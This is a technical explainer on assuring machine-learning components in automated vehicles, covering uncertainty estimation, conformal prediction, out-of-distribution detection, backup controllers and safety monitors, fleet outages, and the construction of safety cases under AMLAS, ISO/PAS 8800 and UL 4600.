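A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it correctly labels 90% of the objects to which it assigns 90% confidence. Developers can often improve calibration with *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw output by a constant before turning it into a probability. If a raw output of 4 gives 98% confidence but the model is right in only 88% of such cases, dividing by 2 lowers the confidence to 88%. An unfamiliar object, such as a barrel, with a much higher raw output could still receive 99.99% confidence after the same division. Developers choose the constant using held-out data, and if those data contain no barrels, the constant does not reflect how often the model mislabels them.

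An *ensemble* consists of several models trained for the same task from different random starting points. Suppose four models each give a 50% probability that one object belongs to a given class, but give 98%, 98%, 2% and 2% for another object. The average is 50% both times. All four predictions for the first object are uncertain, which points to noise in the input. The predictions for the second conflict, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Developers can measure this difference using entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit for both objects. The entropies of the individual predictions average 1 bit for the first object and 0.14 bits for the second. Subtracting that average from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives 0 bits for the first object and 0.86 for the second, which estimates how much of the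 uncertainty is due to missing knowledge.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the models can all make the same mistake. Four models that had learned a rising curve from the same speed data would all call the barrel a cyclist.

Bayesian methods assign probabilities to many possible versions of a model instead of choosing one. The exact calculation is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it, for example by repeating a prediction with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) instead models the errors of a finished network. The network has over two million parameters and estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft's nose wheel is from the centreline. The paper describes the network's error with a *Gaussian process*,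 a statistical model in which nearby inputs have similar errors and uncertainty typically grows with distance from the data. The result depends on which inputs the developers assume are near each other, which is far from obvious for camera images.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

*Conformal prediction* adds a region to any trained model's prediction that contains the true value with a stated probability. For example, if a model predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, the maker can use this method to draw a region that contains the pedestrian's actual position 90% of the time.

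1. Hold out calibration data that played no part in training, here 19 recorded pedestrians.
2. Score the error for each, here the distance in metres between predicted and actual position: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.6, 4.0.
3. Take the quantile. With n cases and a permitted miss rate δ, this is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Here k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th score is 2.6 m.
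4. Draw a circle with a radius of 2.6 m around each new prediction.

The guarantee is

P(new error ≤ k-th smallest calibration error) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee holds because the new pedestrian's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks among all the errors, so it has an 18/20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest. The argument does not require a good model or normally distributed errors, although a poor model makes the circle larger.

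The method requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 20 cases is equally probable. As with the Good–Turing estimate, repeated images of one pedestrian should therefore count once. High coverage also requires many calibration cases, at least 99 for a region with 99% coverage and 999,999 for one that misses once in a million. The method is therefore useful for controlling frequent prediction errors, but it does not avoid the need for large amounts of data to prove a very low crash rate.

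For a classifier, the score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label, and the output is a set of labels. If the set is "pedestrian or cyclist", the planner can leave room for both. The guarantee does not cover objects for which the model has no label, such as a ladder.

### Average coverage and changed traffic

The 90% is an average over situations, not a guarantee for each one. If 80% of cars drive straight on and their regions are right 95% of the time, while the other 20% turn and their regions are right 70% of the time, the average is 90%. The turning cars may well be the ones that cross the vehicle's path.

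Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested conformal prediction on 49,787 recorded paths from nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. A very simple model, assuming constant speed and direction, predicted where each road user would be after six seconds. They drew 1,000 paths for calibration, tested the resulting region on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average radius was 24 m and the average coverage was 90.1%, which met the 90% target. However, only 55% of the individual calibration sets gave a region that covered at least 90% of the other paths. A maker calibrates only once, so it could get one of the 45% that fell short. Corrected versions of the method raised the share that met the target to between 89% and 100%, with radii of 25 to 27 m. A circle 50 m across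 fills a whole junction, so a planner would need a much better prediction model to make such a region useful.

The same experiment shows what happens when conditions in use differ from those in calibration. The errors were nearly the same in Boston and Singapore, although a maker would expect a change of city to matter. But when Long and colleagues calibrated on cars driving straight and tested on cars that turned, coverage fell to 66.9%. A maker could miss a change in the mix of manoeuvres within one city. *When Environments Shift* (2026) also lists traffic density, visibility and social norms as possible causes of such shifts.

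*Weighted* conformal prediction corrects for a known shift by weighting each calibration case, as in importance sampling, by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the calibration data. Suppose cars drove straight in 90 of 100 calibration cases and turned in 10, but in the new area half of the cars turn. Each straight case then has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each turning case 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 10 turning cases now have half the total weight, and the whole set is about as informative as 36 unweighted cases. If no calibration case included a turn, weighting could not correct for the shift.

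Another option is to allow for a shift of unknown kind but limited size. In Long and colleagues' test, this restored coverage of the turning cars, with radii of 30 to 37 m instead of 20 m, but the user has to state the size of the shift in advance.

*Adaptive* conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts as results come in. After each prediction, it updates the permitted miss rate:

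new rate = old rate + γ × (target − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the region missed and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the rate by 0.9 percentage points and enlarges the next region, while a success raises it by 0.1 points. Over a long period the share of misses approaches the target whatever the traffic does. But the method learns from misses. Ten in a row bring the rate from 10% to 1%, and any of the ten could have been a collision.

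The vehicle itself can also cause the shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) explains that developers usually collect data while some other controller is driving, and people respond differently to the new one. For example, a car that keeps larger gaps may lead more drivers to cut in. The paper proposes recalibrating on data recorded under the deployed controller, adjusting the controller, and repeating until the regions stop changing. An assessor can ask which software was driving when the maker recorded its calibration data.

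### Out-of-distribution detection

An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is 1 minus the model's highest class probability, but the barrel example shows that this score is weak. Other scores measure how far the network's internal representation of the input lies from those of training examples. For models that predict movement, *Forecasting the Past* (2026) hides part of the path that a road user has already taken, has the model forecast it, and bases the score on how much learning from the error would change the model's parameters. This score might be high for a pickup being towed backwards, which looks ordinary but moves oddly.

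Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose a car meets 1,000 objects an hour and one in 100,000 is unfamiliar, which is one every 100 hours. Assume that the scores for familiar and unfamiliar objects follow bell curves of equal spread, and that unfamiliar objects score 3.6 standard deviations higher on average.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the familiar average | Unfamiliar objects detected | Familiar objects flagged | False alarms |
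|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 95% | 2.5% | 25 per hour |
| 3.09 | 69% | 0.1% | 1 per hour |
| 4.26 | 25% | 0.001% | 1 per 100 hours |

A car that stopped at every alarm in the first row would be undrivable, even though that row would look good in a research paper. In the last row, alarms are rare enough to act on, but the detector misses three out of four unfamiliar objects. This is a reason for the car to respond mildly to weak alarms, such as by slowing down, and to stop only for strong or persistent ones.

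Researchers usually report FPR95, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains that a perfect detector scores 0% on this measure and a useless one about 95%. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and *ALOOD* (2026), which looks for unknown objects in lidar data, instead use FPR95 for the share of unfamiliar examples that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. A manufacturer's reported FPR95 of 3% can therefore mean either few false alarms or few missed anomalies.

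*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares recent detectors that mark unfamiliar objects in road images pixel by pixel. The table gives the share of ordinary pixels that four of these detectors wrongly flag when they detect 95% of anomalous pixels.

| Test set | LARAD | PixOOD | UNO | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 2.5% | 54.3% | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 0.07% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
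| RoadAnomaly | 4.0% | 4.3% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 11.6% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 6.3% |

PixOOD is by far the best of the four on Lost & Found and by far the worst on the anomaly set. Anyone assessing it for approval on only one of these test sets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its performance on the other. Even at a good value such as 2.5%, later processing has to recognise about 26,000 pixels of a one-megapixel image as harmless.

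Mu and colleagues trace some failures to developers' practice of training detectors on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, which often teaches the detector to look for strange textures. A traffic cone or rubbish bin has a familiar texture but is a hazard in the middle of a lane. For LARAD, Mu and colleagues moved such objects from the roadside onto the road in over 6,000 training images. They attribute LARAD's weaker result on Lost & Found to the many tiny, isolated obstacles there, where the surrounding layout helps little.

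Detectors that score whole objects can also miss unknown objects because they only score what the underlying model has detected. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) trained object-detection models on driving images from the BDD100K dataset and tested them on general photographs of other things. One model detected nothing in 59% of the images in one test set, so there was nothing to score. Depending on the type of score, the systems correctly identified only about 3% to 9% of the unknown objects. The usual measures do not show this because they leave out objects that the model did not detect. The photographs were not road scenes, so these percentages do not apply to traffic. But an assessor should ask what share of all unknown objects the system found, as well as how well it scored those it detected.

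### Why no detector covers every shift

A detector raises no alarm if a new situation produces only inputs that it accepts. Such situations always exist, because a different mixture of accepted inputs is itself a new situation. At a street party, for example, every person, table and parked van is familiar, and only the combination is new. A detector that examines combinations considers more of the scene, but it also accepts some combinations, and a new mixture of those would go unflagged too. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in 2021 that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar data matter.

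Some changes do not show in the input. Pedestrians in two cities may stand at the kerb in the same way but wait in one city and step out in the other, so a vehicle should respond differently to the same image. Black ice can look like wet asphalt, and if the camera does not record the difference, no analysis of its images will reveal it.

A maker can therefore claim only that its detectors work on a stated list of shifts. The claim becomes stronger if the assessor tests it with objects and conditions that the maker did not choose. Combining detectors also helps if they fail in different places, as LARAD and PixOOD do, though their false alarms add up. For shifts not on the list, the vehicle needs protection that does not depend on recognising that the situation is unfamiliar.

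### Monitors, backup controllers and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A common design, based on the *Simplex architecture* that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, separates performance from safety. A complex controller, here the trained one, normally drives. A simpler backup controller can do much less, perhaps only hold the lane and brake, but engineers can check it thoroughly. A monitor switches control between them.

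The monitor can run an out-of-distribution detector on the inputs, compare camera and lidar data, check that the main computer still responds, or test each planned movement against a physical limit. It has to switch while the backup can still reach a safe state, because waiting until the main controller has done something dangerous is too late. It should also return control only after a clear improvement, since otherwise the two controllers may alternate several times a second.

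*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a well-known set of such physical limits, often called a safety envelope. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance and automated driving systems, published it in 2017. It defines safe distances ahead and to the side, and rules for right of way and for places where the view is blocked. The distance to a car ahead is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

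where v is the vehicle's own speed and u that of the car ahead. During its response time ρ the vehicle might still accelerate at a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

For two cars travelling at 60 km/h, one behind the other, the minimum safe distance is 30 m if the rear car responds within 0.5 s, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the maker assumes that its vehicle always brakes at 6 m/s² or more, the distance falls to 17 m. When the gap becomes smaller than the safe distance, the vehicle has to respond within its response time by braking at the assumed minimum rate or harder.

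RSS mathematically excludes collisions if its assumptions hold and everyone follows the rules. But on a slippery road the vehicle may not reach the assumed braking rate b, and a car ahead that hits a wall stops faster than the assumed maximum B. Other drivers also tend to move into larger gaps, so makers have a commercial reason to choose optimistic values. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions such a model has to make but does not set their values, so an assessor has to ask for the values and the measurements behind them.

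RSS also assumes that the positions and speeds it receives are correct. If the perception system misses a ladder, RSS cannot flag the danger. A monitor that shares its cameras and object-detection model with the main controller can check the driving decision but will repeat any error in perception. A separate radar or lidar system that brakes for any solid object, however it is classified, depends less on the training data. But it also produces false alarms, for instance from steam or a drifting plastic bag.

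### Timing one fallback

Suppose the main computer of a driverless car fails on a motorway at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s). The backup has its own power supply, sensors and brake control, and the car has a hard shoulder to aim for.

| Phase | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor waits for three missing signals | 0.3 s | 8 m |
| Backup takes control | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| Indicates and checks the shoulder, slowing at 1 m/s² | 3.0 s | 79 m |
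| Moves over, still slowing at 1 m/s² | 5.0 s | 111 m |
| Brakes to a stop at 3 m/s² | 6.6 s | 65 m |
| Total | 15.1 s | 269 m |

To bring the car to its *minimal risk condition*, the backup has to spend 15 seconds steering, watching the traffic behind and finding the shoulder. If it can only hold the lane and brake at 4 m/s², the car stops after 7.4 seconds and 110 m, but in a live lane.

This calculation also limits the car's speed in normal driving, before anything fails. If the backup's sensors reach only 80 m and it brakes at 4 m/s², it cannot stop from 100 km/h for a queue it has just detected. It can stop from at most 84 km/h. The maker has to cap the speed, improve the backup's sensors or show that the backup can safely brake harder. An assessor can find this fault on paper by comparing the backup's range with the top speed of the operating domain, and can confirm it on a track by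 cutting the main computer's power at the worst moment.

If the driver is allowed to look away, the car must give them time to take over before it stops itself. Regulation 157 requires the lane-keeping system to be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond to a request to take over (MarkLines hosts a copy). The system must generally wait at least ten seconds before it begins the stopping manoeuvre, so it must still be able to drive for that long after it finds that it should hand over. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 m in ten seconds and another 96 m while braking at 4 m/s², the deceleration that the regulation generally tells makers not to exceed. After a severe failure, when the system may be unable to keep driving for ten seconds, the regulation allows the manoeuvre to begin at once. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' collection of UN working papers would similarly require the system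 to fall back to a minimal risk condition, rather than just switch off, when too little time remains for a handover.

### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose the backup has stopped the car in its lane at night, and a driver approaching at 120 km/h recognises it from 100 m away. The driver covers 50 m in a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, brakes at 7 m/s² over the remaining 50 m, and hits the car at 73 km/h. Stopping in time would have taken about 130 m. Level crossings, tunnels, flooded roads and fire station exits are also bad places to stop.

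Moving to a safer place can also cause harm. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. Pulling over would have been appropriate after many other collisions, but the system had not recognised where she was.

A maker can compare the risks of continuing and stopping if it can estimate them. For example, a car with a weak sensor might have a one in 10,000 chance of a collision for each kilometre it continues at low speed, and a one in 1,000 chance of being hit if it stops in its lane. Driving 1 km to the next exit would then be a tenth as risky as stopping, and stopping would be safer only if the exit were more than 10 km away. Such estimates are feasible for a known fault, but in an unfamiliar situation nobody knows how likely a collision is, so designs usually slow the car first and keep both options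 open.

Stopping a car in a motorway lane mitigates one risk but does not minimise all of them, and the newest UN texts reflect this difficulty in their wording. A draft change to the global regulation, published by UNECE, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

### One cause, many stopped cars

One real fleet has 829 cars. If each car stops independently once every 10,000 hours and blocks the road for ten minutes, the average number stopped at any moment is about 0.01. But a shared cause can stop all 829 at once.

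On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is right. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. The city's transport agency reported in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator, that the 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, so somebody had to retrieve the car in up to 64 cases. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo has kept the length and location of the stops confidential, so the largest number of cars stopped at the same time is not public.

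A calculation with invented staffing shows how such a backlog grows. In this example, 20 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, so together they can release 40 cars a minute. On a normal day, each of the 829 cars asks once an hour, which makes about 14 requests a minute, and hardly any car waits. During the power cut, each car drives for five minutes before it meets a signal it has to ask about. At 40 releases a minute, only 200 cars are moving at any time. The other 629 are standing at junctions, each for about 16 minutes. Preventing the queue would take about 75 workers.

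Reducing the requests works better than adding staff. If the cars in this example asked at only one dark signal in ten, the original 20 workers could cope. Waymo is doing this by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they proceed more decisively. The drawback is that humans check fewer decisions, and Waymo had introduced those checks out of caution. Suspending the service earlier would also have helped, as Koopman told Newsday. He called the event an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. But suspended cars still have to park somewhere, and Waymo returned its cars to their depots in waves.

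The failure in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026 was more abrupt. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped because of what the police called a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). They did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Nobody was reported injured, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of some cars being hit from behind.

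Tests of a single car would reveal neither problem, because one car that stops and waits for help is behaving as designed, so an assessor has to examine the fleet as well. The maker can list everything its cars share, such as map servers, data links, remote staff and the software release, and simulate the loss of each one at the busiest hour. The useful results are how many cars stop in live lanes, how many can reach the roadside without outside help, and how long it takes to clear the rest.

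## Building and judging the safety case

Scenario tests, failure-rate bounds and onboard monitors each support a limited statement about a vehicle. To inform the decision on its release, the maker has to show in a *safety case* how these statements together establish acceptable safety. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The 2026 UN rules require makers to document one.

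A safety case consists of claims (statements that can turn out true or false), arguments for why lower claims support a higher one, and evidence such as test results. Engineers often draw it as a tree in *Goal Structuring Notation*, which also has symbols for assumptions and context, such as the operating domain.

### One branch, from the top claim to the test data

The following branch is invented, for the driverless shuttle whose operating domain includes streets with working lamps at night.

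| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The shuttle is free of unreasonable risk in its domain |
| Argument | The maker has found the relevant hazards, and each stays within its share of the safety target |
| Claim about one hazard | The shuttle kills a pedestrian at night at most once in 100 million hours |
| Claim about behaviour | With a pedestrian in its path at night, it fails to brake in time at most once in 100,000 cases |
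| Claim about the camera model | The model misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians at 50 m |
| Claim about the backup | A separate lidar brake fails for at most 1 in 100 of the pedestrians whom the camera model misses |
| Evidence for the camera claim | 3,000 pedestrians in test recordings, none missed |
| Doubt | People labelled the recordings by looking at the same camera images |

The maker starts from the EU's indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and allots a tenth of it, 10⁻⁸, to pedestrians at night. It assumes that a pedestrian is in the shuttle's path at night once in 100 hours of operation and that one collision in ten is fatal. The permitted probability of failing to brake is then

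10⁻⁸ / (0.01 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵

Together, the camera and lidar claims give 1/1,000 × 1/100, the same figure. The 50 m distance is the 43 m the shuttle needs to stop on the most slippery permitted surface, plus a margin. With no misses among 3,000 pedestrians, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.1%, so the evidence appears to support the camera claim exactly.

The doubt could defeat the argument, because if a person in dark clothes is invisible in the images, the labellers overlook them too and the test cannot count the model's miss. Suppose the maker checks the same drives with a thermal camera and finds 40 more pedestrians, 30 of whom the model missed. The miss rate is then 30 in 3,040, about 1%, and the shuttle would kill pedestrians ten times as often as the target allows. The maker would have to retrain the model, reduce the speed at night or improve the backup.

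The lidar claim has a similar weakness. Some dark fabric reflects little laser light, so the people the camera misses may also be the hardest for the lidar to detect. The maker therefore needs to test the lidar on 300 pedestrians the camera model missed, because a test with 300 ordinary pedestrians would not support the claim.

### Claims about the trained component

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, organises the claims about a trained component. It begins with the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers allocated to the component, then covers model requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument.

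At the requirements stage, developers turn what the vehicle needs into measurable properties of the model's output. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a component has to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 m away. One requirement is that the model detects any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Others are that it does so in all the lighting conditions of the domain and whatever the person's pose. The 0.93 is only an illustration, but it shows how a measurable requirement can differ from the original need. If the figure refers to single images, a model could meet it while missing everyone briefly or while never detecting 7% of people. One way to check a requirement is to simulate a vehicle whose perception only just meets it and see whether the vehicle is safe.

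The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. To check completeness, developers can divide the domain into combinations of conditions and look for combinations with no data. For 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven weather conditions and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. Such a check might reveal that no image shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Hawkins and colleagues allow developers to leave gaps if they explain why each one is acceptable. They illustrate the risk of imbalance with a medical example, a kidney-failure model for which 93.6% of the training data came from men.

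Some training decisions that seem purely technical also affect safety. For example, five candidate models may all meet the minimum accuracy for every class of object, while each is best at a different class. Choosing one of them determines which errors will be more common on the road. AMLAS therefore calls for a log of such decisions and the reasons for them.

For verification, a separate team collects data meant to make the model fail and hides it from the developers, who could otherwise fix the individual examples without fixing the weakness behind them. The team can also use mathematical proof, but has to work out what the result means for road conditions. A proof that the output stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06 is little evidence of how the model behaves in rain.

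The safety case needs a separate claim about deployment because a model that passed its tests on a workstation may respond too slowly on the car's computer, or receive slightly different images from the production camera. The maker tests the integrated system in operational scenarios and keeps a log of erroneous behaviour.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete case of this kind for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. The case was large even though the operating domain was deliberately minimal, because AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of safety evidence. The team found that simulated training data were especially weak as negative examples, the scenes that should not trigger braking. A real street has countless harmless things that might resemble a person, and a simulator contains only those that somebody has put into it.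 They also found that the formula for ranking candidate models encodes essential trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it.

AMLAS accepts the vehicle's safety requirements without checking them. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also criticises the amount of manual work AMLAS requires and the weak connection between its arguments and the safety case for the whole system.

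### ISO/PAS 8800 and the missing calculation

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers many of the same topics for road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard requires. Nolte and colleagues report that it applies to models that produce predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge", so software that only follows fixed rules is not covered.

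ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside the older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) illustrates this with a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The developers first decide which parts stay under ISO 26262 and which need ISO/PAS 8800. A system with complex sensors, such as cameras, would also need ISO 21448. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), work under ISO/PAS 8800 begins with the safety argument and the requirements, before data collection and model development. Weaknesses found in operation lead to new requirements.

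A maker can follow the specification correctly and still aim for the wrong error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the component, which has not been done for Level 3 systems. Nolte and colleagues describe the same gap. For the shuttle, this means converting 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour into 1 missed pedestrian in 1,000. The calculation depends on guesses about how often people are in the shuttle's path and how well the lidar compensates for the camera's errors. An assessor should ask for it before looking at the model's test results.

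*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) analyses how a large language model in a vehicle could delay steering, and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. It also distinguishes assurance by the model's provider from assurance by those who build the model into a vehicle. A car maker that buys a model may have no access to its training data, and would then need either evidence from the provider or controls around the model that work without that evidence.

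### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes operation without human supervision. The standard lists topics that the case must address, including risk analysis, testing, software tools, data integrity, maintenance and interaction with people who are not driving. The list helps to find omissions. For example, a maker might have excellent evidence about pedestrian detection but none about what happens if a mechanic remounts a sensor at a slightly wrong angle.

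The standard sets no pass mark for safety, as UL's *Intent and key principles* explains, so the maker has to choose and defend its own target. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and says design teams are expected to add topics for their own vehicle and domain. A maker that answers every listed prompt and adds nothing has probably treated the standard as a checklist.

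ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4, including cybersecurity where it affects safety. A maker can use ISO/TS 5083 to plan the vehicle's development, ISO/PAS 8800 for the trained parts, and UL 4600 to check the argument in the finished safety case for gaps.

### Recording doubts as defeaters

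A tree of claims shows why the maker believes the vehicle is safe, but not why the maker might be wrong. *Assurance 2.0*, an approach developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, adds these reasons for doubt to the case as *defeaters*. The maker investigates each one and then refutes it, changes the system or the claim, or accepts the doubt and explains why. The case is ready when nobody can identify a remaining doubt that would change the decision.

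Earlier work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute distinguished defeaters by what they attack. For the shuttle's camera claim, they could be:

- A drive in which the model missed a pedestrian at 50 m would contradict the claim itself.
- The flawed labels cast doubt on the evidence.
- If all 3,000 pedestrians were filmed in summer, the evidence may be correct, but the claim about the whole year does not follow, because people wear darker clothes in winter.

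The last kind is easy to overlook because every document in the case can be accurate. More summer recordings would not resolve the doubt.

A team can resolve 200 defeaters by listing doubts that it already knows how to answer, so the number resolved does not measure safety. It is more informative to know who raised the doubts and how many led to a change in the vehicle, its domain or a claim.

### Probabilities for claims, and the taxiing aircraft

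Some researchers assign a probability to each claim and use these to calculate confidence in the top-level claim. The result depends heavily on how the doubts are related. If a case needs 50 claims to be true and the assessor is 99% sure of each, the probability that all are true is 61% if the doubts are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods and showed that they can produce implausible results. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) examines whether they work for large cases.

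In their 2020 study of a pilotless aircraft taxiing along a runway, Asaadi and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the aircraft's nose wheel was within 2 m of the centreline. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a conventional controller steered. They had earlier studied the network alone and predicted the range of its errors. In familiar conditions, the ranges that should have contained 68% and 95% of the errors contained 68% and 91%. The predicted uncertainty rose noticeably in fog and in the evening. But even an accurate network does not guarantee that the aircraft stays near the centreline, so the later study modelled the whole system.

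The model was a *dynamic Bayesian network*, which updates probabilities as new observations arrive. It combined the aircraft's previous position, the neural network's estimates, a second assessment of the image and a check for unusual images. It also forecast the position up to two seconds ahead. If the probability of being outside the limit reached 30%, the claim no longer held, and the aircraft could then slow down or stop.

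The researchers tested the model and the neural network in a flight simulator under conditions that neither had encountered in development. The table shows how often each correctly detected that the aircraft was outside the limit, and how often each raised a false alarm when it was within the limit.

| Neural network trained in | Tested in | Violations recognised: network / model | False alarms: network / model |
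|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 | 95% / 100% | 15% / 0% |
| | Clear, 10:15 | 87% / 100% | 17% / 0% |
| | Overcast, 7:30 | 85% / 100% | 13% / 0% |
| Clear weather only | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% / 99% | 0% / 20% |
| | Clear, 11:45 | 20% / 80% | 0% / 2% |

In overcast weather at 12:15, the network trained only in clear weather missed almost every violation. The Bayesian model caught nearly all of them, but it would have interrupted the aircraft in a fifth of the cases when the aircraft was safely inside the limit. In clear weather at 11:45, the Bayesian model still missed one violation in five.

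The study shows that a system can check a claim from its safety case while operating, but it is much weaker evidence that the probabilities can be trusted. Decision trees trained on about 37,000 images made the second assessment of the image, so the monitor was itself a learning-enabled system and needed its own assurance. The 30% threshold came from engineering judgement. A distance from a centreline is also far easier to define than unreasonable risk on a city street.

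### Updating the case during operation

The taxiing study was part of work on *dynamic assurance cases*, which change with the system and its surroundings. Asaadi and colleagues separate two kinds of update. A machine can recalculate a probability many times during a journey and react to the result. The written argument exists to convince people, so it makes more sense to revise it at defined points between journeys.

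Standards for road vehicles now include the slower kind of update. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* describes a safety case under UL 4600 as continuing throughout the system's life. In practice, the maker attaches measured indicators to important claims and reopens a claim when its indicator crosses a threshold. The shuttle's maker assumed that a pedestrian would be in the shuttle's path at night once every 100 hours. If a new night bus stop raises this to once every 20 hours, the expected number of deaths rises fivefold, even though the camera model is no worse. The maker would notice only if it had recorded the assumption and kept counting such encounters.

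### End-to-end models

An end-to-end system's single network may never produce a list of pedestrians, so the shuttle's camera claim would have no output to test. The maker could test only the claim above it, that the vehicle fails to brake at most once in 100,000 cases. By the zero-failure bound, this requires about 300,000 encounters without a failure. Testing separate camera and lidar claims requires 3,000 pedestrians for the camera and 300 for the lidar. Testers can find these by staging difficult cases.

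Developers can recover some intermediate evidence. They can train the network to display the objects it has detected, although its driving may not depend on what it displays. They can also erase a pedestrian from a recorded scene and compare the network's responses with and without the person. If it still brakes, it may be reacting to the crossing rather than the person, and might fail to brake for someone crossing elsewhere. Adding an emergency brake outside the network restores part of the original argument, because the maker can test the brake separately.

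In its October 2026 proposal to the UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan acknowledges that end-to-end systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. One of its concerns is that the cause of an accident can be difficult to find. Japan suggests that the group identify the main issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amending the rules. Japan does not yet propose a specific test or limit.

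The opposing view is that evidence about behaviour is enough and regulators need not look inside the network. The UN rules already lean towards judging behaviour, since the draft global regulation, as Sidley notes, did not mandate any specific technology. People on the street need the car to stop, and claims about intermediate steps such as detection can mislead about whether it will. The Uber car in Tempe detected the pedestrian well before it hit her, so a claim about detection alone would have held.

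Nolte and colleagues support part of this view. In their example, a car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is staying in the lane at a speed too high to stop in time. Engineers can identify this behaviour, and test whether the car slows down, without knowing how the software works. But Nolte and colleagues call this a "starting point", and they also derive requirements for the trained parts, for instance that the training data contain labelled areas where a parked vehicle blocks the view.

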